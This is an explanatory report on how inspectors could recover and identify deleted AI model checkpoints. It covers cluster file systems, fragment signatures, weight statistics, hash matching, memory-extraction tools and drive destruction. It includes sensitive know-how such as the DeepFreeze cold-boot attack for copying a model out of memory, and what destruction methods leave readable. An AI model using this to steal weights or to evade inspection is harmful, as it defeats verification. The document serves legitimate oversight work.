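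The times in days apply to ordinary use, but they are not forecasts of how long a deleted checkpoint lasts, because they assume that the whole system is free and that only checkpoints are written. If live data fills 80% of the space, the 37 days shrink to about a week.

Other work also writes to the same drives. DeepSeek stores intermediate results of its chatbot's calculations on 3FS so that it does not have to repeat them when users send similar text, and this continues after training ends. If these writes averaged 10 GiB/s (an assumption, as DeepSeek has published only reading speeds), they would total 20 PiB in 24 days, not counting checkpoints.

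Deleted data could survive much longer because of the order in which 3FS reuses space. If 3FS picked free space at random, over a third of the old data would remain after the cluster had written its whole capacity once, and about 14% after twice. 3FS instead prefers groups that are already in use. A run that keeps only its three latest checkpoints needs room for four, about 50 TB or 0.2% of the system. In an extreme case, each new checkpoint would overwrite the one just deleted, while remnants elsewhere stayed untouched for months.

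The last few checkpoints from a run are therefore likely to be the best preserved, since the run wrote nothing after them. They are also the ones an inspector would most want.

Deleted data may also survive in flash that the servers cannot address. If this spare capacity is 7% of the advertised capacity (also an assumption), the cluster has about 3.1 PB of it, or 1.1 TB per drive. That is enough for about 120 checkpoints of 12.6 TB, each stored twice. At the 6% to 25% that Wei and colleagues found in their drives, the spare capacity would be 2.7 to 11 PB.

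This is the most old data the spare flash could hold, and the real amount is probably far lower. A drive uses its spare flash as working space, so at any moment some of it is blank and the rest holds whatever the drive replaced most recently. After an operator fills the whole system with random data, each drive's spare flash would hold scattered pieces of many files, and reading them requires access through the controller. Those pieces might be enough to identify a declared model but not to rebuild one.

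### How other file systems differ

Lustre is common on scientific supercomputers. GPFS, which IBM now sells as Storage Scale, is common in both companies and research centers. Ceph is free, and many cloud providers use it. The table shows how each system is usually set up, though an operator can change this.

| System | How it divides a file | Protection against failed drives | Snapshots | After a delete |
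|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3FS | Chunks of 64 KB to 64 MB over chains of servers | Two or three copies | Not among the features DeepSeek lists | A background program removes the chunks |
| Lustre | Stripes, often 1 to 4 MB, over as many storage targets as the user chooses | Usually erasure coding inside each storage server | If the servers use ZFS | The storage servers free the parts shortly afterwards |
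| GPFS | Blocks of up to 16 MB over all drives in a pool | Copies or erasure coding | Built in | The system frees the blocks unless a snapshot needs them |
| Ceph | Objects, 4 MB by default, placed by a formula | Three copies by default, or erasure coding | Built in | A queue removes the objects at a limited rate |

Erasure coding protects data using less space than full copies. In a common form, the system splits each stretch of data into eight pieces and calculates two more from them. Any eight of the ten pieces are enough to restore the other two. This takes 25% extra space, compared with 100% for a second copy.

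Full copies are much better than eight plus two for an inspector trying to rebuild a model. If a random half of all the pieces on the drives were gone, 75% of the chunks would still have a copy left with two copies, and 88% would with three. With eight plus two, the inspector could restore only about 5% of the stretches in full. The difference matters less for identification, because half of the original pieces would still be readable on their own. The two calculated pieces look like noise unless the inspector combines them with others from the same stretch.

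Lustre also makes it harder to work out where a recovered piece belongs, because deleting a file removes its layout from the metadata server. The storage servers often keep a note with each part of a file identifying the file it came from, but freeing the part removes the note. Ceph is more like 3FS because each object's name contains the file's number and the object's position in the file.

Many systems delay deletion on purpose, which helps an inspector more than any laboratory method:

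- Google's original file system renamed a deleted file and waited three days by default before collecting it, according to *garbage collection*, a set of study notes on its design. Until then, a user could still read the file or restore it. A user who deleted it a second time skipped the wait.
- MooseFS's *mfstrashretention*, a manual page, describes a setting for how long the system keeps each deleted file in a trash directory.
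- JuiceFS, which keeps its data in object storage, also moves deleted files to a trash area before it removes the data beneath them.
- Apache Ozone moves the record of a deleted file to a separate table and clears the data later in several steps.
- NetApp's WAFL frees the space of a large deleted file gradually, according to *storage literature notes on free space* (2024), because doing it all at once would be expensive.

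These delays protect users from mistakes or keep the system fast. An operator can usually shorten them or empty the trash by hand, but has to know the delays exist and remember to do it.

Some old data also stays in storage because removing it costs money. *Discard-Based Garbage Collection for Distributed Log-Structured Storage Systems in ByteDance*, a 2026 paper, describes the storage layer used by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. This layer only adds data to the end of files. To remove stale data, it copies the live parts of a file to a new one and deletes the old file. Frequent copying wears out the drives, while infrequent copying wastes space, and together these cost ByteDance millions of dollars a month. Its engineers developed a method that can also discard stale parts of a file without copying the live parts, which would presumably leave less for an inspector to find.

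### What forensic researchers have done

Forensic researchers have mostly studied systems much smaller than an AI cluster. In 2014 Ben Martini and Kim-Kwang Raymond Choo examined XtreemFS, a distributed file system from a European research project, and proposed a procedure for collecting evidence from such systems. They recommended starting with the services that record which machines hold which data, because the pieces on the storage machines are hard to interpret without those records. This order also suits 3FS, whose FoundationDB records are small enough to copy within minutes or hours.

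In 2017, Jan-Niclas Hilgert, Martin Lambertz and Daniel Plohmann addressed a related problem with ZFS, which combines several drives into a pool and spreads files over them. Standard forensic software was designed for file systems that each occupy one drive, so they extended the Sleuth Kit, a widely used free forensic toolkit, to read ZFS pools. Florian Bausch wrote a tool called Vampyr, which reads Ceph's storage format directly from a drive without a running cluster.

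None of these projects dealt with thousands of drives or files of several terabytes, but they show that an examiner can read distributed storage without the operator's software once the format is known. For 3FS, working out the format would mostly mean reading the published code. A secret file system would be much harder to work out, and an inspectorate might need the operator's engineers to explain the format or hand over the source code.

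An inspectorate could also rebuild a running cluster in a laboratory by copying the drives and starting the copies with the same software, but it would have to prevent the software from removing leftover data. When a 3FS storage server returns after an outage, it compares its chunks with those of the other server in its chain and removes any that the other no longer has. A server that was off when somebody deleted a checkpoint may still hold its whole share of the checkpoint, but it would lose that data if reconnected to the cluster.

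### Copies outside the live system

Snapshots, backups and discarded drives are easy for an operator to forget, because deleting a file from the live system does not affect them.

Snapshots of checkpoints can take up little space. A run that saves a checkpoint every half hour for three months writes tens of petabytes, but a snapshot retains only what existed when the system took it. If the run keeps its three latest checkpoints and the system takes a daily snapshot, keeping each for a week, the snapshots hold at most 265 TB of checkpoints. That is a little over 1% of the space on a system the size of DeepSeek's, so an administrator could leave the schedule running without noticing the space it uses. An inspector who found these snapshots would have 21 intact checkpoints and could recover the model by copying files.

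Many computing centers exclude their fast storage from snapshots and backups, and warn users that they may lose anything they leave there. Researchers therefore tend to copy the final weights, and perhaps a few milestone checkpoints, to slower storage that the center backs up. Commands run on the cluster cannot reach copies on tape. An LTO-9 cartridge, a common type, holds 18 TB, enough for the entire 12.6 TB training state or for eight copies of the 16-bit weights.

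An inspector should ask for the backup software's catalog before looking through the tapes. It lists the files on each tape with their sizes and dates, so it may reveal a training run even if the operator has destroyed the tapes. The metadata may have its own backups. FoundationDB can continuously back up its contents and restore them to a chosen moment, and a backup from before the deletion would show the names, sizes and layouts of the missing checkpoints.

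Failed drives hold less complete data, but nobody can erase them remotely. BestHub's *Inside DeepSeek 3FS* describes how, when a drive fails, 3FS marks its storage areas as offline and copies the missing chunks from the surviving servers. The failed drive keeps everything it held at that moment, including remnants of earlier checkpoints, and later deletions don't affect it. Assuming 1% of drives fail each year, a cluster with 2,880 drives loses about seven during a three-month run.

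If those seven drives had all failed at the same time, they would together hold about 0.5% of a checkpoint. In practice, each holds pieces of different checkpoints, saved at different points in the run. The pieces therefore can't be used to rebuild a checkpoint, but they could show that the same model was on the cluster over several weeks.

Replaced drives may still be readable, since operators often retire drives that still work but are slow or report too many errors. Some go back to the manufacturer under warranty, and others stay on a shelf until a contractor collects them for destruction. The cluster's maintenance records should list the serial number of every drive that staff replaced and where it went. If a drive encrypts its contents, the inspector will also need the password or key it used when staff replaced it.

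## Recognizing a model from fragments

Even without the deleted index, an inspector can read any leftover blocks that the drives have not erased and that are unencrypted or can be decrypted. These blocks have no file names and are mixed with logs, text, pictures and other users' work. The inspector has to work out which blocks came from a model, which model it was, and possibly how they fit together.

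### Signatures and headers

Many file formats start with a few fixed bytes, called a signature, that programs use to check the file type. Forensic software searches raw data for the same bytes. Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025), in *Breaking SafetyCore*, list the marks that identify AI models inside phone apps. They used one of these marks to quickly find the model in SafetyCore, an Android service that detects nude images.

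The table covers some of those formats and three others that are more common in data centers. A tensor is a block of numbers, such as a matrix of weights.

| Format | Typical use | What to look for | Includes the model's design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| safetensors | Published weights | An 8-byte number, then a curly bracket and a list of tensors | Names and shapes of tensors only |
| PyTorch | Training checkpoints | A ZIP archive containing a file named data.pkl | Usually names and shapes only |
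| GGUF | Reduced versions for desktop computers | The letters GGUF at the start | Yes, for designs the software knows |
| TensorFlow Lite | Phones | The letters TFL3 after the first four bytes | Yes |
| ONNX | Moving models between programs | Layer types beginning with "onnx::" | Yes |

The opening bytes of a PyTorch file identify it only as a ZIP archive, a format Word documents also use, so the inspector has to check what the archive contains. PyTorch's version of Adam labels its two moments "exp_avg" and "exp_avg_sq", so a list of tensors with those labels shows that the file held optimizer state. Without such a list, the labels prove nothing, because they also appear in PyTorch's source code, which is on every machine in the cluster.

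A safetensors header is the most informative fragment an inspector could hope for. The 8-byte number at the start gives the header's length, and the header then lists every tensor in the file. The entry for one matrix in Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion weights would look like this if the whole model were in a single file:

`"model.layers.0.mlp.down_proj.weight":{"dtype":"F16","shape":[4096,11008],"data_offsets":[524296192,614473728]}`

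The entry gives the name, the type of number (16-bit), the shape, and where the data begins and ends. Suppose only the first 4 KB of the file survives. That is room for about 35 entries, which cover the two large tables for the vocabulary and three complete layers:

| Tensors | Shape | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output tables for the vocabulary | 2 of 32,000 × 4,096 | 262,144,000 |
| Attention matrices in one layer | 4 of 4,096 × 4,096 | 67,108,864 |
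| Feed-forward matrices in one layer | 3 of 4,096 × 11,008 | 135,266,304 |
| Normalization in one layer | 2 of 4,096 | 8,192 |

One layer therefore has 202,383,360 weights. The list breaks off before the last layer, but the inspector can work out the number of layers from the header length given at the start of the file. The nine entries for a layer take up about 1,040 bytes and the whole header is about 33,500 bytes, so the model has 32 layers. With one last normalization tensor of 4,096 weights, the total is 6,738,415,616, which is the model's true size, worked out from 4 KB of a 13 GB file.

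Large models are split into many files, each with its own header, and usually come with a small index file that lists every tensor in the model. Either the index or a few headers would give the model's size.

A header doesn't include the code that uses the weights to compute answers. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares the file formats of five widely used frameworks. PyTorch's weights-only files and TensorFlow's training checkpoints work only for someone who already has the code defining the model. For a common design, an inspector could guess the code from the tensor names.

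### Telling weights from noise

Most surviving blocks will have no header. A 5 GB file has about 1.2 million blocks of 4 KB, and the header takes up only the first few. The rest contain only numbers, and an inspector has to recognize them by their statistics.

A weight in bfloat16, the usual 16-bit format for training, has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the rough size of the number, as a power of two) and seven for precision. The weights in one tensor tend to follow a bell curve centered on zero, so most of them have one of a few exponent values. If they followed the curve exactly, the eight exponent bits would carry only about 2.5 bits of information.

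In 2025 Tianyi Zhang and colleagues published DFloat11, a method that losslessly compresses 16-bit models to about 11 bits per weight. It works because the eight-bit exponents in the language models they examined each carried about 2.6 bits of information, while the other eight bits of each weight were almost random.

The pattern is obvious even in a single 4 KB block, which holds 2,048 such weights. One of the two bytes in each weight contains the sign and most of the exponent. If the weights follow a bell curve, six of the 256 possible values make up over 90% of those bytes, compared with about 2% for any six values in encrypted or well-compressed data.

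The 32-bit numbers in a training checkpoint show the same pattern every four bytes instead of every two. Adam's second moment is even easier to spot because it is an average of squares and can't be negative. A block of 1,024 small numbers, none of them negative, would be a good hint that someone was training a model.

*DeepFreeze* (Won, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) used a simpler rule to find 32-bit weights in a copy of a computer's memory. It skipped valid text and accepted a long run of numbers as weights if at least 90% of them lay between −5 and +5. Random data would fail this test because only about half of all 32-bit patterns fall in that range, but sound recordings and physics simulation results could easily pass it.

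On a cluster like DeepSeek's, the chatbot's stored intermediate results are a more troublesome source of false alarms because, like model weights, they are large arrays of small numbers. But a training run writes nearly the same weights to a new location with every checkpoint, and cached results should not repeat this way. An inspector who found twenty blocks whose numbers differed only in their last digits would have good evidence of training. This method is untested, and finding the matching blocks would take some engineering.

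Quantized or compressed versions of a model are harder to recognize. Weights in 8-bit floating point carry up to 6.5 bits of information per byte, so a few kilobytes are still enough to distinguish them from noise. A 4-bit version is closer to noise, and a model compressed with something like DFloat11 would look almost random.

Researchers have worked for two decades on programs that infer a fragment's file type from its bytes. In *Scalpel3*, Waguespack, Goodwin and colleagues (2026) trace the development of these programs from simple byte counts to neural networks that distinguish 75 types. They note that most tests use shuffled, labeled blocks, which are far tidier than the data on a real drive. An inspectorate would do better to train such a program on model files and on whatever else the cluster normally stores.

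### Matching a fragment to a known model

If the inspector has a copy of the suspected model, the easiest test is an exact comparison. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and two different pieces practically never share one. In 2010 Simson Garfinkel and colleagues proposed hashing small blocks of known files and searching a drive for blocks with the same hashes. One matching distinctive block is enough to show that the file, or a copy of part of it, was once on the drive.

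Garfinkel and Michael McCarrin developed this into a full search method in 2015. They found that some blocks, such as tables of steadily rising numbers inside Office documents, turn up in many unrelated files, so the software has to ignore them. Blocks of trained weights should rarely cause this problem.

A hash list for a large model is small. The 2.1 TB of Mistral Large 4 divides into about 510 million 4 KB blocks. At 32 bytes per hash, the list takes up 16 GB, which fits in one server's memory.

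Exact matching fails easily, though. If the operator saved the same weights in files of a different size, each tensor may start a few bytes earlier or later within its block, which changes every hash. A training checkpoint holds the weights as 32-bit numbers, which don't match hashes made from the 16-bit version. Further training changes many of the weights slightly, so the blocks that contain them no longer match either.

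Comparing the numbers themselves avoids these problems but takes more computing. The inspector can round the 32-bit numbers to 16 bits and look for short matching runs instead of whole blocks. Each 16-bit weight carries about 10 bits of information, so a run of 16 weights (32 bytes) normally occurs in only one place, even in a model with a trillion weights. For a model that has had further training, the inspector can calculate the correlation between a block and the matching stretch of the original. For 2,048 weights from unrelated models, the correlation would almost always lie between −0.1 and 0.1, while for a lightly retrained copy it would be close to 1.

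A secret model has no published hash to look up, but the inspector can still rule out the published models. If a large set of fragments clearly comes from a big model and matches no published one, the inspector has reason to ask the operator what it is. Comparing fragments from two sites could also show that both held the same secret model, even if nobody knows what it was.

### How many blocks to read

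An inspector who only wants to detect a model doesn't have to read the whole storage system. If remnants make up a share f of it, and the inspector reads n blocks at random places, the chance of hitting at least one remnant is

1 − (1 − f)^n

The chance that a single read misses is 1 − f, so the chance that all n reads miss is (1 − f)ⁿ. The table applies the formula to 20 PB of storage.

| What survives | Share of 20 PB | Reads of 4 KB for a 95% chance | Data read |
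|---|---|---|---|
| One whole training checkpoint (12.6 TB) | 1 in 1,600 | 4,800 | 19 MB |
| 1% of the 16-bit weights (21 GB) | 1 in 950,000 | 2.9 million | 12 GB |
| 0.01% of the 16-bit weights (210 MB) | 1 in 95 million | 285 million | 1.2 TB |
| One 4 MB chunk | 1 in 5 billion | 15 billion | 61 TB |

The reads in the second row would take under a minute on 670 hard drives of 30 TB each. Each drive would handle about 4,300 reads, and a hard drive can do roughly 100 random reads a second.

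If the file system's index still shows which space is free, the inspector can read only that space and need fewer reads. If live files fill 80% of the system, the same 21 GB makes up five times as large a share of the free space as of the whole system, and 570,000 reads are enough.

False alarms are a bigger problem than speed. In the second row, the inspector can expect about three hits on real remnants. If the recognition program wrongly accepts one block in a thousand, it will also report 2,900 unrelated blocks. The inspector can filter these out by reading the data around each candidate. Weights come in long runs, so a real hit inside a 4 MB chunk has up to a thousand similar blocks around it. Checking 2,900 candidates this way means reading another 12 GB.

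The formula assumes that the inspector can read the remnants. Ordinary reads can't reach remnants in trimmed or spare flash, or in the holes that 3FS punches in its files. The effective f there is zero, so no number of reads will find anything, and a clean result doesn't show that the storage never held a model.

Sampling also finds weights rather than headers. A 2.1 TB model stored in 5 GB files has only about 420 headers, which random reads would practically never hit, so finding them takes a full scan. This is quite feasible on flash. At the 8 TB/s read speed DeepSeek measured, scanning all 44 PB of its drives would take about an hour and a half. On hard drives a full scan takes more than a day.

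### Putting the pieces in order

Carving works well on files stored in one unbroken stretch. Waguespack and colleagues tested Scalpel3, a free carving program, on disk images holding 80,549 pictures, documents, archives and Linux programs. When every file was unbroken, Scalpel3 recovered exact copies of all but 24 or 25. PhotoRec, a widely used older tool, recovered about 5,000 fewer, mainly because it got the ends of the Linux programs wrong. These programs have no end marker, so Scalpel3 calculates their length from tables inside the file.

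A safetensors file has no end marker, but its header gives the position of the last tensor and therefore the file's length. Adding the format to Scalpel3 would take an entry in a settings file and a short program that checks the header. That might be all an inspector needs for the long, unbroken checkpoints on hard drives.

Split files are harder to recover. The researchers also split some of the pictures by inserting unrelated data in one test, moving a run of blocks elsewhere on the disk in another, and doing both in a third. The table gives the share of the split files that Scalpel3 restored exactly, using 128 parallel threads on a workstation. The ranges cover two runs.

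| Format | Unrelated data inserted | Blocks moved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNG | 100% | 99.8% | 99.1–99.3% |
| GIF | 100% | 99.2–99.4% | 96.6–96.8% |
| JPEG | 100% | 28–30% | 19% |

Wrong joins are easier to detect in some formats than in others. Each section of a PNG has a checksum, a short number calculated from the section's contents. If one block is missing, Scalpel3 can calculate the checksum that block must have and look it up in a table of all the blocks on the disk. A JPEG has no such checksums, and a wrong block often decodes for a while before anything looks wrong, so the program has to judge by whether the picture continues smoothly across the join.

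Model weights are harder to reassemble from fragments than JPEGs because any 4 KB block of weights can follow any other without violating the format, and there is no image to check for errors. Waguespack and colleagues list formats without internal structure among the program's limitations, and they did not test any AI model format. Their disk images were also small, at 103 to 256 GiB.

PyTorch checkpoints use the ZIP format, which stores a checksum for each tensor. The checksum can confirm a correct reconstruction, but it is less useful for finding a missing block in a big cluster. A 32-bit checksum has about 4.3 billion possible values, and 20 PB contains 1.2 trillion blocks of 16 KB, so about 280 blocks would produce the right checksum by chance. If two blocks are missing, there are roughly 10^24 possible pairs to check.

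The storage system's records are therefore more useful than any carving program. On 3FS, each chunk's label gives the file it belongs to and its position in that file, at least until the database removes the entry.

A dispute in a copyright case shows how much can depend on file names and folder structure. Experts for The New York Times and other newspapers suing OpenAI searched its training data on machines that OpenAI had set up for them. In November 2024 the newspapers' lawyers told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased the search results stored on one machine. OpenAI had recovered most of the data, but without the folder structure and file names, and the lawyers said they could no longer use it to show where their clients' articles had gone into the models. OpenAI disputed this account, blaming a change to the machine that the newspapers had requested, and saw no reason to think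 that any files were lost. Each recovered file could still be read on its own, unlike an unnamed piece of a weight matrix.

### Models rebuilt from memory

Researchers have rebuilt whole models from the memory of running machines, where a model is complete and decrypted. Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024) did this in *AI Psychiatry* with a tool called AiP. They wanted to help investigators examine models that keep learning after release, for instance in self-driving cars, and so no longer match any stored copy.

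AiP starts from copies of the main memory and the GPU memory. It finds the list of objects that the Python program is using, and in it the object that describes the model. From there it collects the name and shape of each tensor and follows the stored addresses to the weights. The weights are usually in GPU memory, where the tensors lie back to back with no markers between them, so they can't be separated without the records in main memory. For weights on a disk, a file header provides the same information.

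AiP rebuilt all 30 models tested, covering five designs under each of six versions of TensorFlow and PyTorch. Each rebuilt model had exactly the same accuracy as the original. The recoveries took between 74 seconds and six hours. AiP also worked on two models in the middle of training, using a new copy of the memory every five minutes. In some TensorFlow memory images, it had to discard hundreds of invalid tensors, including some that the program had released but not yet overwritten.

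The largest model had 94.6 million weights, about 1/11,000 as many as Mistral Large 4, and ran on one GPU. A model spread over thousands of GPUs would require copying memory from all of them at nearly the same moment.

A follow-up tool, Zen, also recovers the program code that goes with the weights. It compares a recovered model with a library of open models, then adds the changed code to the closest match so that the model runs again. Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues presented Zen in *Achieving Zen* (February 2026) and tested it on seven well-known open models and 14 modified versions of them, with up to 8 billion weights each. Zen matched all 14 modified versions to the correct original model, and all 21 recovered models performed as well as before or very nearly as well.

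In the Zen experiments, 13 of the 14 modified models could not run from the recovered weights and standard components alone, because their developers had written custom code. An inspector who recovers a complete set of weights from disk fragments may therefore still not have a working model. The code is small, though, and the developers probably have copies on their laptops.

Zen scores the similarity of models' designs and code separately, and an inspector with a file header can compare only the designs. Using the design score alone, Zen would have picked the wrong parent for two of the 14 models and had a tie for another. It also scored the designs of Llama 2 and Llama 3 as 99% alike, although Meta trained them separately. A header is good evidence of a model's size and family, but an inspector can't tell from it which member of the family the model is.

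The library also always contained the correct match, so the tests don't show what Zen would do with a secret model unrelated to any open one. Both tools need an intact copy of memory, and hardware that encrypts memory would prevent them from getting one.

DeepFreeze describes an attack on a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, that was feeding a model to an Intel accelerator. Won and colleagues cooled the computer's memory to −30 °C with a can of compressed air so that its contents would outlast a brief loss of power. They then restarted the computer with their own program, which copied the memory out. At −30 °C, 99.96% of the memory's contents survived, but only 62% did at −10 °C. The equipment cost less than $10. Encrypting the model file would not have stopped the attack, because the computer has to decrypt a model before using it.

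All 100 attempts on each of six small image-recognition models recovered the design, with an error rate of 0.04% in the weights. Accuracy fell by at most 0.5%.

None of these experiments recovered a deleted checkpoint from a drive. Scalpel3 works on drives, but its developers tested it on pictures and documents. The other three experiments started from memory that still held the whole model.

### What a missing piece does to a model

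The DeepFreeze results give some idea of how much damage a model can tolerate. Scattered errors are often harmless, because a flipped bit in the last digits of a weight barely changes it. A flipped exponent bit can produce a huge weight, which is easy to spot. Won and colleagues halved any weight outside −5 to +5 until it fell inside, which was good enough at low error rates. The same fix would also help an inspector who reads flash chips directly and cannot correct every error.

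When the researchers simulated 1% of the 1s turning into 0s, an error rate seen in earlier attacks of this kind, the recovered model's accuracy fell by as much as 70%. They restored most of the lost accuracy by training it to imitate the original model's answers. An inspector can't do this if the operator has deleted the original.

Lost chunks leave holes in the weights rather than scattered errors. A 4 MB chunk holds about 2 million 16-bit weights, an eighth of one attention matrix in the Llama 2 example. The simplest repair is to fill the hole with zeros. In most language models each layer adds its result to a running total, so a layer with a hole adds too little or something slightly wrong, while the other layers still run. Andrey Gromov and colleagues found in 2024 that they could remove up to about half of the layers from some open models, with a little retraining, before scores on question-answering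 tests fell sharply.

Some weights matter far more than others. In 2024, Mengxia Yu and colleagues showed that setting a single weight to zero in a Llama model with 7 billion weights could destroy its ability to produce sensible text. So one missing chunk could ruin a reconstruction that is 99.9% complete.

A chunk in the wrong place is probably worse than a missing one, because it adds full-sized wrong values to the model's calculations. The eight chunks of one attention matrix can go in 40,320 orders. If the rest of the model is in place, the inspector can try them all and keep the order that lets the model predict ordinary text best. This doesn't work when hundreds of matrices are scrambled at once, because the model still produces nonsense whichever one the inspector rearranges.

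The usual reason to rebuild a model is to find out what it could do. If a damaged copy passes a test of some dangerous ability, the original very probably had that ability too. If the copy fails, the inspector can't tell whether the original lacked the ability or the missing weights provided it.

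## Destroyed drives and destroyed records

An operator can also destroy the drives themselves. Thorough destruction leaves nothing for a carving program to read, but laboratories have recovered nearly all the data from some drives that looked ruined.

### The hard drive from Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. One of its hard drives held measurements from an experiment on how xenon flows when stirred. According to Scientific American's *Hard Drive Recovered from Columbia Shuttle Solves Physics Problem*, the researchers had received about 85% of the data by radio during the flight, but needed all of it to test their theory.

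Searchers found the drive in a dried-up lake bed, and six months after the Columbia accident a NASA contractor sent it to Kroll Ontrack, a data recovery firm near Minneapolis. Computerworld's *Researchers recover data on disk that survived Columbia crash* reports that the circuit board had burned almost beyond recognition, the chips had come loose and all the plastic had melted. The seal had also burned away and let dirt in, and the heads were bent.

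Jon Edwards, an engineer at the firm, cut away the metal around the platters, cleaned them with a chemical solution and put them in a spare drive with a new motor. He then tried different firmware versions until the drive worked. The job took two days and recovered 99% of the data. The physicists published their results in April 2008.

The recovery worked for several reasons:

- The platters had not warped, and their film was still magnetized.
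- The gouges and pits were in places where the drive had not yet written anything. Fox News' *Data Recovered From Space Shuttle Columbia Hard Drive* credits this partly to the old DOS operating system, which kept data together instead of scattering it.
- The drive was about eight years old and stored its data at a low density, so each scratch destroyed little. Edwards told Computerworld that it tolerated damage much better than newer drives.

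Accounts differ on how much data the drive held. Fox News describes a 340 MB drive that was half full, while Ontrack (2017) reports 240 MB of data on a 400 MB drive. Pederson (2008), in *Space Shuttle Columbia Hard Drive*, gives the amount of data as 340 MB, but that was probably the drive's capacity.

Edwards also tried two other drives from the wreck but recovered nothing, because the heat of re-entry had left their metal unable to hold a magnetic charge. Heat therefore mattered more than the fall or the six months outdoors. An inspector who finds drives in a burned building can't tell from the casing whether their data can be recovered.

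Recovering data from a current drive would be much harder. Each platter in a ten-platter, 30 TB drive holds 3 TB, nearly 9,000 times the capacity of the whole Columbia drive. Even allowing for the larger platters, that is at least 4,000 times as much data per square millimeter. Modern drives also store settings tuned to their own heads in a chip on the circuit board. A laboratory can move this chip to a spare board, but not if the chip has burned.

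When a 12.6 TB checkpoint is spread evenly across 3,300 drives, recovering 99% of one drive's share yields less than 4 GB. That is still plenty to compare with a declared model, so ruined drives are worth collecting.

### How to destroy a drive on purpose

In its July 2025 draft, NIST listed five ways to destroy a drive: shredding, pulverizing (grinding to powder), disintegrating into small particles, melting and incinerating. Bending a drive, cutting it or shooting a hole through it may leave parts that a laboratory can read.

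The US National Security Agency has precise rules for sanitizing storage devices, which its staff and contractors must follow. The table shows the main methods in the NSA's *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026) and its lists of approved equipment.

| Device | Degaussing | Largest piece allowed | Burning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional hard drive | Accepted if the platters are then bent or punched | 2 mm | Above 670 °C |
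| Heat-assisted hard drive | Not accepted | Not accepted at any size | Above 670 °C |
| Flash drive | Not accepted | 2 mm | Above 500 °C |
| Magnetic tape | Accepted | About 2 mm | Above 650 °C |

The temperature for hard drives is just above the melting point of aluminum (660 °C), the usual material for large platters. It is also well above the roughly 450 to 500 °C at which the film of a heat-assisted drive loses its magnetization. The drive uses this effect to write data, heating the film with a laser.

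The rule for heat-assisted drives matters for AI clusters because the largest hard drives now use that technology. An operator that followed NSA's manual would need a furnace to destroy them. Few companies have a suitable one on site, so most would have to ship the drives, which would leave records with the carrier and the furnace operator. But private companies don't have to follow the manual, and many would use a shredder instead.

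Machines that only bend or punch platters are common. To pass NSA's evaluation, such a machine has to deform every platter in a drive within 30 seconds. At that speed, one machine would need about 27 hours for 3,300 drives, roughly as long as overwriting them all at full speed. Ten machines would take less than three hours. Staff would also have to pull each drive from its server.

NSA (2026) warns that machines that bend a drive's platters do not sanitize it on their own, because a bent platter is still magnetized. An operator in a hurry might well skip the degausser, so bent platters from a rushed cleanup are worth keeping, even though they cannot spin in an ordinary drive.

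The same list, dated April 2026, includes 20 bending and punching machines that are still in production, but apparently none that disintegrates a whole hard drive into 2 mm particles. So an organization bound by the list would have to either degauss and bend its conventional hard drives or burn them.

In its draft, NIST advised against shredding or pulverizing drives unless they hold only the least sensitive data, because both methods may become ineffective as drives store data more densely and use harder materials. This is compatible with NSA's 2 mm rule, which requires much smaller pieces than many industrial hard drive shredders produce. These machines often cut strips two to four centimeters wide, so a packaged flash chip, which is little more than a centimeter across, can pass through undamaged.

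An inspector given a bin of shredded flash drives should therefore look for whole chips first. A laboratory can read an intact chip as the San Diego group did, though it faces the same obstacles of scrambling and error correction. If the drive encrypted its data, the chips are almost certainly useless, because the shredder will usually have destroyed the controller too.

### Why a degausser does nothing to flash

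Degaussing a hard drive erases the data and the marks that guide its heads, so the drive never works again. Degaussing doesn't work on flash, which stores data as electric charge.

Wei and colleagues expected this but thought a degausser might still make the chips unreadable, because a strong, changing magnetic field drives electric currents through their metal layers. They tested seven flash chips that stored one, two or three bits per cell, using a hard drive degausser that the NSA had evaluated. It applied a rotating field of 14,000 gauss in the plane of the chips, about as strong as the field in a hospital MRI scanner, and an alternating field of 8,000 gauss at right angles to it. All seven chips kept their data.

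The group tested bare chips, not whole drives. A degausser might still damage a drive's controller or power circuits, leaving a drive that looks dead but has intact chips. Such a drive would be useful to an inspector, and an operator could produce many of them by degaussing a mixed load of hard drives and flash drives. The NSA notes that the two can look identical at first glance.

Some hard drives, called hybrids, also contain flash memory, and NSA's manual treats any data-center hard drive made after 2012 as a possible hybrid. Staff may disintegrate or burn a hybrid whole, but if they degauss it, they must also remove the circuit board and destroy it under the rules for flash. On current drives, this flash mostly holds the drive's own records and perhaps a little recently written data, so at best it could help with detection. An inspector who receives a pallet of degaussed hard drives should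 still keep the circuit boards.

Degaussing is also becoming less reliable on magnetic disks. The field has to overcome the film's coercivity, its resistance to being remagnetized. Manufacturers have raised the coercivity to keep smaller magnetic regions stable, and NIST warned in the draft that existing degaussers may be too weak for some newer disks. Labels often omit the coercivity, so an operator has to ask the manufacturer. Degaussing can also make a device inoperable without erasing its data, so a drive that no longer works may still hold data.

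Degaussers can also weaken. According to NSA, those that use electric pulses lose strength gradually with repeated use, and those with permanent magnets can lose it permanently after a hard knock or at temperatures above about 49 °C. NSA wants staff to test the machine before every session. An operator who rushed thousands of drives through one machine without testing it might have erased the last ones less thoroughly than the first.

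### How much fits on a 2 mm fragment

In 2024 Samsung's engineers described a flash chip with 280 layers of cells, four bits in each cell and 28.5 gigabits per square millimeter. A 2 mm square of it holds 114 gigabits, or about 14 GB, so the whole 128 GB chip would break into only nine such squares.

The other figures in the table are estimates from the capacity and dimensions of typical products. The hard drive stores 1.5 TB on each side of a platter, over an area of about 54 cm². The LTO-9 tape cartridge stores 18 TB on 1,035 meters of tape 12.65 mm wide.

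| Material | Data on a 2 mm square | As 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| LTO-9 tape | 5.5 MB | 2.8 million |
| Platter of a 30 TB hard drive, one side | 1.1 GB | 550 million |
| Flash chip, 28.5 gigabits per mm² | 14 GB | 7 billion |

One side of the platter fragment could hold about three times the data on the Columbia drive. If the flash fragment stored nothing else, it could hold a complete model with 7 billion weights, or about 0.7% of the weights of Mistral Large 4, which needs 2.1 TB.

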